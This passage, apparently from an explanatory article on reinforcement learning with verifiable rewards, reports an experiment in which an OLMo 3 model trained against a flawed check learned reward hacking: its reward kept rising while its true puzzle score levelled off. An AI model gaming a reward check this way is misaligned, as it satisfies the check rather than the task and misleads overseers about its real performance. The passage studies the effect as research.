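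To test the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that differed only in the check used as the reward. With the original check, the reward kept rising after about step 250 while the model's score under the renaming check levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming check, the two scores stayed together. The design isolates the effect of the check, though only in one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

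*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of such results. In one, RLVR tolerates wrongly accepted outputs, and any hacking comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies the hacking. The pair of runs supports amplification, at least for a flaw that works every time. The tolerance found in other experiments may depend on errors that the policy can't predict. For example, the policy never exploited the planted flaw that gave a reward only half the time.
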